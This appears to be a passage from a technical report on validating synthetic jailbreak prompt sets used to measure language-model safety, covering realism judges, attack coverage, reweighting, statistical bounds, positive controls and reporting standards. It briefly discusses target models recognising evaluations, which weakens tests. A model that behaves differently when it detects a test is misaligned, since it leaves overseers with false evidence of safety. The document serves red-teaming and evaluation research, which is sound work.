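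Including obvious fakes shows whether the judges can spot fakes at all. *OSynth (2026)*, which presents a set of synthetic meeting transcripts, describes a test with 24 people who had passed attention checks. They correctly identified 79.6% of the transcripts from a simpler generator but only 56.3% of the OSynth ones. Without the first figure, the second could have meant that the participants were careless. The 56.3% was still above chance, so people could tell the OSynth transcripts from real ones slightly more often than not.

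*Measuring eval awareness* reports that model judges also tend to pick whichever transcript comes second as more realistic, and that even with the order balanced, win rates often make tests look more realistic than the same models' ratings of single transcripts do. The preference for the second transcript could contribute to this gap. Suppose a judge always picks the second item in half of the pairs and is right 90% of the time in the rest. With balanced order, synthetic prompts win half of the first group and 10% of the second, or 30% overall, compared with 10% if the judge were right 90% of the time on every pair. Showing each pair in both orders reveals how often the answer depends on position.

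Ratings of single transcripts are also closer to the target model's situation, since a deployed model receives one conversation, not a pair in which exactly one is known to be fake. An evaluator should therefore collect both single ratings and pairwise comparisons. It also helps to know whether the prompts or the setting around them make a transcript recognizable as fake. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds (2026)* reports win rates for full transcripts and for transcripts without material such as system prompts and tool definitions.

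A win rate well above 50% is also a warning. If judges pick the synthetic prompt as real 80% of the time, they can easily separate the two sets but are labeling them the wrong way round, perhaps because the synthetic prompts match their idea of a real user better than the real prompts do. An equivalence test with a range such as 45% to 55% would catch win rates that are too high or too low. With 400 independent pairs, the confidence interval is about five points either side, so even a win rate of exactly 50% would only just pass.

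Reusing items across pairs makes the effective sample smaller than the number of pairs. Fifty audits and 25 real conversations give 1,250 possible pairs, but one badly written audit loses in 25 of them. The margin of error should therefore reflect the number of separate prompts, conversations and judges. These judges also learn nothing from labelled examples, so a trained discriminator, like those used to measure distance between datasets, might still separate two sets that the judges can't.

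When the judges agree on a clue, the evaluator can run the target model on prompts with and without it, as with differences in formatting. If the failure rate stays the same, removing the clue will make the prompts look more realistic but won't make the results more accurate.

### Why realistic prompts can still miss attacks

A pairwise test, like reading prompts one at a time, misses mode collapse because each judgement covers only one generated prompt. If a generator memorised one real attack and returned it 1,000 times, judges would still pick the copy as the real prompt in about half of its pairings with similar real attacks.

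Matching makes missing attacks even harder to detect, because the evaluator pairs each synthetic prompt with a real attack of the same kind and leaves out real attacks that have no synthetic counterpart. In the Fellows' test on 100 held-out messages, the researchers took every description from a real WildChat message, so the variety came from WildChat. When an auditor model has to write its own descriptions, the requested attacks are limited to those it comes up with.

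Filtering prompts with a realism judge can reduce coverage. Suppose 20% of real attacks are blatant and a generator reproduces that share exactly. A judge that tends to mistake harmful prompts for unrealistic ones rejects 60% of the blatant prompts and 10% of the others. Blatant attacks then make up only 10% of the remaining prompts, half their true share, even though the rejected prompts were as realistic as the attacks they imitated.

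## Deciding what the results allow one to claim

Varied and realistic prompts can still omit the attacks that a target model handles worst. If the model answers every test prompt safely, the evaluator has evidence of its safety on Q, the distribution of prompts the generator writes. How far that evidence applies to P, the distribution of real attacks, depends on how Q relates to P, which can't be determined from the test.

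### Why a clean result needs a linking assumption

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, proves that a clean result on prompts from the generator's distribution, Q, places no upper limit on the failure rate under the attackers' distribution, P. In the proof, a model fails on every prompt in a group that the generator hardly ever writes but attackers nearly always use, and on no other prompts. Its failure rate is then close to zero under Q and close to 100% under P.

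For example, suppose that one synthetic prompt in 10,000 is in Zulu but 95% of real attacks are, and that the model fails on every Zulu prompt. A test with 1,000 synthetic prompts would find no failures about 90% of the time, even though 95% of real attacks succeed.

Nobody expects attackers to behave like this, but the test doesn't rule it out. The reasons for ruling it out come from knowledge of attackers, and the linking assumption has to include them. If an evaluator reports only that there were no unsafe responses, readers will tend to assume that the test prompts were typical of real attacks.

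### What an assumption about coverage buys

Let $w$ be the share of real attacks that belong to the kinds in the test, and let $r$ be the model's failure rate on those attacks. As with a guard's catch rate earlier, the unknown rate on the rest must lie between 0 and 1, so

$$wr\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[h(x)]\ \le\ wr+(1-w).$$

If $r$ is 1%, the range depends heavily on coverage:

| Share of real attacks covered | Lowest possible failure rate | Highest possible failure rate |
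|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.85% | 15.85% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 10.9% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 1.99% |

Running more prompts of the same kinds hardly narrows the range. At 90% coverage, the upper limit would be 10% even if the model answered an unlimited number of prompts without failing.

The formula also uses the failure rate on real attacks of the covered kinds, which the evaluator has to infer from synthetic attacks. If a generator writes only clumsy role-play attacks, role-play counts as covered, but the measured failure rate may not hold for the role-play that skilled attackers use.

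The reference sample can help estimate $w$. In the earlier Good–Turing example, about 15% of further attacks from the same source would use new tactics. A generator that reproduced every known tactic would therefore cover about 85% of attacks from that source, and possibly a smaller share of attacks from other sources.

An evaluator can lower the upper limit by arguing that the model would not fail on every uncovered attack. If the model would fail on at most 30% of them, the limit at 90% coverage falls from 10.9% to 3.9%, the true rate in the earlier two-family example. Tests on held-out attack families can suggest a failure rate for uncovered attacks, though it may be too optimistic.

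A different assumption limits how far the proportions can differ. If no kind of attack is more than $B$ times as common in real use as in the synthetic set, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[h(x)]\le B\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[h(x)].$$

If no prompt is more than $B=5$ times as likely among real attacks as among the synthetic prompts, a failure rate of at most 0.6% on the synthetic prompts implies a rate of at most 3% on real attacks. If the generator never writes some kind of real attack, no finite $B$ exists, and the synthetic failure rate no longer gives an upper bound on the real one.

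### Reweighting the synthetic results

When a generator writes every kind of attack but in the wrong proportions, the evaluator can correct the failure rate by importance weighting. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) describes the usual setting, called covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each outcome for a given input doesn't. The evaluator multiplies each result by the ratio of the input's probability under P to its probability under Q:

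$$\hat r_P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the model fails on prompt $i$ and 0 if it does not.

Model A from the report's first example fails on 2% of role-play attacks and 30% of encoded ones. Real attacks are 90% role-play, while the synthetic set is evenly split. Role-play results get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and encoded results a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The estimate is

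$$0.5\times1.8\times2\%+0.5\times0.2\times30\%=4.8\%,$$

which is the true rate, whereas the unweighted result was 16%.

Now suppose the generator writes only role-play. The set contains no encoded prompts, so the estimate is 0.9 × 2% = 1.8%. An evaluator can detect the gap from the average weight, which should be 1 when the synthetic prompts cover everything in P but is 0.9 here. The missing 0.1 is the share of real attacks that the generator never writes. But evaluators often rescale the weights to average 1, which changes the estimate to 2% and hides the gap. The gap is also hidden if the evaluator takes the proportions from a reference sample that has no encoded attacks either.

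Families that are present but rare cause a milder problem. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that importance weighting can be unstable in finite samples. If a family makes up 10% of real attacks but only five of 1,000 synthetic prompts, each of the five gets a weight of 20, so a single failure among them raises the estimated rate by two percentage points. One remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.5 reduces a weight of 20 to about 4.5, which makes the estimate less noisy but leaves some of the bias.

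Another remedy is to cap the weights. *CORA* (2026), which concerns agents that operate mobile phones, weights test cases by how common each app is in recent use compared with the test data, and limits how large or small a weight can be. It does not claim that this restores its method's original guarantee. An evaluator could weight attack families the same way after labelling the families in a sample of recent attacks.

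Weighting by family assumes that the synthetic and real prompts within each family are equally difficult. Leaving out a relevant variable can bias the weights (*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, 2026). For instance, if real role-plays run to several pages and synthetic ones to two sentences, correcting the share of role-play prompts doesn't correct for the difference in length.

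The model also has to respond to a given prompt in the same way during the test and in use. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) shows that changing a model's settings can break this assumption. Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that should include the correct one a chosen share of the time, in this case 90%. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, the sets met this target when the researchers calibrated the method under the deployed settings, but included the correct answer only 63.9% of the time on average when they calibrated it under other settings. On another dataset, the average effect was only a few percentage points. An evaluator should therefore test the model with the settings and safeguards it will have when deployed, since reweighting prompts can't correct for a difference in the system.

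### Attackers respond to the defences

Even a perfect sample of attacks goes out of date. In this invented case, a developer finds that most successful attacks use one template and trains the model to refuse it:

| Attack | Share last month | Share next month | Failure rate before the fix | Failure rate after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular template | 80% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Less popular template | 20% | 60% | 1% | 1% |
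| New method | 0% | 30% | 8% | 8% |

Old traffic will often make a fix look better than it is, because developers repair the weaknesses they can see in their logs and attackers move to the ones that remain. Suppose the failure rate last month was 4.2%, and it falls to 0.2% when the developer runs last month's attacks on the repaired model. Attackers then abandon the blocked template, and next month's rate is 3.0%, 15 times the predicted rate.

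The problem is worse before a release, because nobody outside the developer has attacked the new model yet. Its P does not exist, so the evaluator has to predict it from attacks on earlier models.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in June 2026 that its scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. This is a good reason to put a date on any claim about coverage. The proof doesn't give a failure rate, because it shows that a successful prompt exists but not how often attackers will find one. Vassilev recommends that red teams search constantly for new attacks, that developers update the guardrails, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

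Ordinary traffic changes too. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that people often use a deployed system in ways its developers did not expect, which can create new ways to attack it. But ordinary users have no reason to change their requests whenever a developer improves a filter, which may help explain why old WildChat conversations still predict ordinary failures.

An evaluator can measure how quickly predictions go out of date. For example, they can freeze a synthetic set in March, use it to predict April's failure rate, and compare that prediction with the failure rate on the attacks people send in April. After several months of such comparisons, the typical error gives a margin for the next prediction. The margin covers only attacks that the developer detects, and past errors may be a poor guide after a major change to the model or its defences.

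### Claims that do not require knowledge of real attacks

An evaluator can make some useful claims without knowing P. One verified failure shows that the model can produce the harmful output, even if no attacker has ever sent that prompt. Kaur expresses the strength of this evidence using the test's false positive rate $\varepsilon$, the chance that the test reports a failure when the model can't produce the harmful output. A reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model can produce it by $1/\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, even odds become 100 to 1.

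One failure is much weaker evidence about a rate. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. Finding exactly one failure in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 1.54, and finding none multiplies them by 0.77. Kaur warns against comparing either figure with the hundredfold increase, because they relate to different questions.

Comparisons can also avoid claims about P if the evaluator declares Q. Anyone with the generator can check the claim that "Model B failed half as often as Model A on prompts from this generator." Such a comparison helps a developer see whether an update made a model worse, or whether a defence works against the attacks it was designed to stop. But if the developer shortens the claim to "Model B is safer", it becomes a claim about real attacks and needs a linking assumption.

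Even when Q is declared, a claim may cover only the exact prompts in the test or extend to other prompts the generator could have written. In its AI 800-3 report, NIST uses statistical models to estimate the broader quantity, which it calls generalized accuracy, for 22 language models on three benchmarks. The broader claim has a wider margin of error because the choice of test prompts adds uncertainty.

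Detecting small differences between models also requires large tests. Kaur calculates that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%. This calculation assumes a separate sample of prompts for each model. Running both models on the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt can require fewer, because some prompts are hard for both.

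A judge's errors can differ between models, for example because the models' answers differ in length or style. To check for this, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compares the judge's calibrated scores with human ratings of a sample of each model's responses. If the average difference isn't zero for a model, the evaluator should recalibrate the judge or make no claim about that model's absolute level.

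A small set of human ratings can also correct the result of a large automated test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, recommends prediction-powered inference for this. In the simplest version, the evaluator measures the judge's error on the human-rated sample and subtracts it from the result on the full set. Suppose the judge marks 3% of 10,000 responses as unsafe. On a random sample of 1,000, it marks 3.5% and people mark 2.5%, so it overstates the rate by one percentage point and the corrected estimate is 2%. This removes the judge's bias, but the corrected estimate is still a failure rate under Q.

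### How much a clean test shows about Q

If a model fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent prompts, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would get through 520 prompts without a failure 59.4% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 2,995 prompts.

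These figures assume that each prompt provides independent information. Generated prompts often come in clusters that share a template or a request, and a model that refuses one member of a cluster is likely to refuse the others. Survey researchers correct for this with the design effect,

$$\text{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\text{DEFF}},$$

where $m$ is the average cluster size and $\rho$ measures how similar the results within a cluster are. A $\rho$ of 0 means they are no more alike than results from different clusters, and 1 means they are always the same.

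With clusters of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and using 153 in the formula more than triples the upper bound, to about 1.9%.

Kaur warns against treating a bound calculated this way as exact. The design effect measures how much clustering increases the variance of an average, but the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures, which can differ between patterns of failure that have the same correlation. If failure rates vary smoothly between clusters, following a beta-binomial model, the bound is about 1.2%. If roughly one cluster in seven is vulnerable and the rest never fail, it is about 1.6%. Kaur recommends reporting the ordinary bound alongside one from a model of the clustering.

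The evaluator also can't estimate $\rho$ from a clean test, because every result is the same. They have to take it from earlier models that did fail, or report the bound for several values of $\rho$. In the worst case, the model always treats the prompts in a cluster alike, so the 520 prompts count as only about 21 and the upper bound is 13%. Many of AdvBench's prompts are near-duplicates, so an upper bound of 0.57% is probably too low for a clean result on that dataset.

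Clustering matters most when coverage is high. If the test covers 90% of real attacks, increasing the bound on $r$ from 0.57% to 1.9% raises the limit for real attacks only from 10.5% to 11.7%. At 99% coverage, it raises the limit from 1.6% to 2.9%.

### Testing whether the prompts can find failures

A clean result is weak evidence of safety if the prompts would not have elicited harmful behaviour from an unsafe model either. Kaur therefore recommends running the same procedure on a positive control, a reference model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour, and recording how often the procedure elicits it.

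The evaluator also needs the rate for a model that is acceptably safe. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one trial finds harm in an unsafe model and $q_0$ the chance for an acceptable one. A trial that finds nothing then carries

$$\kappa=\left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

bits of evidence, where one bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

If an attack campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a campaign that finds no harm provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. Passing about 4,400 individual prompts would provide the same evidence if an unsafe model fails each prompt 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.05%. If the campaign succeeds 90% of the time on both kinds of model, finding no harm provides no evidence, so a high attack success rate alone doesn't make a good test.

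Here, one trial is a whole campaign. An expert who sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the last reply has run one trial, because the prompts are not independent. Repeating the trial means starting again with another person or random seed and sharing nothing between attempts.

An obvious control for synthetic prompts is a copy of the target model without its safety training, which can reveal prompts too garbled to draw harmful output from any model. But this copy would probably answer nearly every harmful request, so it would not reveal that a generator uses only one tactic. To test coverage, one team could train a model to fail on a particular attack family without telling the team that writes the prompts. If the prompts miss the planted weakness, a clean result from them is weak evidence that a model resists that family.

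Evaluation awareness also weakens the control. If the target model recognises the test and the reference model doesn't, $q_1$ is too high for the target, and the target's clean result should carry less weight.

### What to report for each use

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine documents gave enough information to judge how far the results depended on one another.

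The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 shows why it matters whether harm is counted per prompt or per response. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts are treated as independent, the 95% interval for this rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate how often a user would receive a harmful response, which is the more relevant rate for deployment.

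Every validation report should identify the generator and its instructions, any filter on the prompts, the judge and its measured errors, the target model's version and settings, and the test dates. It should also give the number of prompts, clusters and responses per prompt. The rest depends on what the developer wants to claim:

| Use | Additional evidence to report | A claim it could support |
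|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | The exact prompt and response, the policy it breaks, who checked it, and how often it recurs | "The model wrote working malware in 7 of 20 attempts with this prompt." |
| Comparing models | Results on the same prompts by family and generator, the judge's errors on each model, and whether either developer could have trained on the prompts | "Model B failed 1 percentage point less often on this generator's prompts, with a margin of 0.4 points." |
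| Estimating a failure rate | The sources and dates of the real attacks, the share and weight of each family, the assumed coverage and reasons for it, and failure rates on real and synthetic prompts | "If the test covers 95% of current attacks and the model fails on at most 1% of those, the overall rate is at most 6%." |
| Training or testing a guard | TSTR and TRTR for each held-out source and family, the threshold, and false alarms on ordinary traffic | "The guard caught 80% of attacks from an unfamiliar source and flagged 1% of ordinary prompts." |

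A report on finding failures should also list the families the evaluator searched and the effort spent on each, so that readers don't mistake an unexplored family for a safe one.

### Setting pass marks

The baseline used earlier for rankings and distances, which comes from splitting the real prompts in two, is a better starting point than a fixed pass mark such as a TSTR ratio of 0.95. A fixed mark is arbitrary. It may be too strict when two real samples differ by more than that, and too lenient when a missing family accounts for most failures.

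The evaluator repeats the split many times, records the range of results, and then compares the synthetic prompts with real sets of the same size. If the result falls within the range that contains 95% of the comparisons between real sets, the synthetic prompts match the real ones about as well as another real sample would.

The right way to split the real data depends on the claim. Random halves of one source set a strict standard, which suits synthetic prompts meant to replace more prompts from that source. Splits between months or sources usually set a looser standard. For example, a model's failure rate on real attacks might typically change by a factor of up to 1.8 from one month to the next. A synthetic set that predicts next month's rate to within a factor of 1.5 would then be at least as useful as this month's real attacks, but one that is off by a factor of 3 would not.

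Real-to-real variation can't be the only standard, because small samples vary so much that almost any synthetic set would pass. If the real data is split into halves of 30 attacks, one half might produce no failures and the other half three. The evaluator also needs to set a maximum acceptable error, based on the decision the estimate will inform. Suppose a developer will release a model only if its failure rate is below 1%, and the synthetic estimate is 0.4%. An error of a factor of 2 would not change the decision. An error of a factor of 3.6, the average when Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to predict live rates, could put the true rate at 1.4%, which is above the limit.

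For a clean test, Kaur derives the required evidence from the cost of a mistake. Let $L$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let $O_0$ be the odds before the test that the model is unsafe. The clean result has to multiply those odds by no more than

$$\tau=\frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad and the odds are even, $\tau$ is 0.01. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% at this standard takes 915 independent prompts without a failure. It takes 9,204 if both rates are ten times lower, and 92,097 if they are 100 times lower. People will dispute the ratio, which is a judgement, but stating it shows why one developer demands more evidence than another.

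Kaur also recommends that developers publish their harm categories, sampling plan and decision criteria before the test. This matters for synthetic data because an evaluator who can keep changing the generator, the embedding or the pass mark will eventually find a combination that passes.

### What official guidance asks for

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a best-practice guide for outside evaluators. The guide recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring, make test conditions resemble real use as far as practical, check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, vary the test items and watch for contamination. But it excludes red teaming, including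 automated tests of refusals. It also doesn't cover how to build a new evaluation or interpret the results, the two tasks that matter most to someone with a synthetic attack set.

A footnote in the guide points to a closer match in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that test results carry over to real conditions. An evaluator who uses synthetic attacks to support a claim about deployment would need a linking assumption to demonstrate external validity.

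NIST has published several voluntary documents that cover different parts of the problem. In one of them, AI 600-1 (2024), NIST suggests regular adversarial testing to find vulnerabilities and possible misuse. It also suggests checking that the data used to measure risk represent the people who use the system in context. A dataset could meet that suggestion and still represent attackers poorly, because they may be a small and unusual group of users.

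NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks. NIST expects to write further guidelines for other types of evaluation. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) presents a four-stage method, applicable to AI systems in general, for designing tests around an organisation's own goals.

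*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft from November, provides a shared vocabulary for attacks and defences, including those involving language models. Evaluators could use it to label attack families consistently, which would make coverage figures from different developers easier to compare. But shared labels don't show how common each attack is.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing more specific guidance. In November 2025 they published a general overview of AI testing, ISO/IEC (2025) TS 42119-2. Part 7 of the series will cover red teaming, including definitions, attack vectors and methods for planning and running tests. Part 8 is planned to give requirements and guidance for assessing systems that generate text from prompts, with red teaming among the methods. Both parts are still under development, so neither yet sets requirements that an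 evaluator can meet.

MLCommons addresses adversarial prompts directly in its jailbreak benchmark, but keeping the attack set secret doesn't show that the attacks match those in real use.

Synthetic prompts from a generator built on private logs count as personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation if they allow someone to identify a user. Anonymous prompts can still be useless for measuring safety.

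Documentation standards could make validation evidence easier to find. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft meant to become an international standard, includes a template for describing datasets. It requires information that identifies the dataset and recommends describing what the dataset contains and how it was built. In the basic template, evidence of the dataset's quality and fitness for use is optional, so a developer could document a synthetic attack set correctly without reporting any validation.

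The draft lets any interested party write a stricter version, called a profile, for a particular kind of data. A profile for synthetic attack prompts could require the evidence of fitness and add fields for the generator, the filter, the reference sample and the linking assumption.
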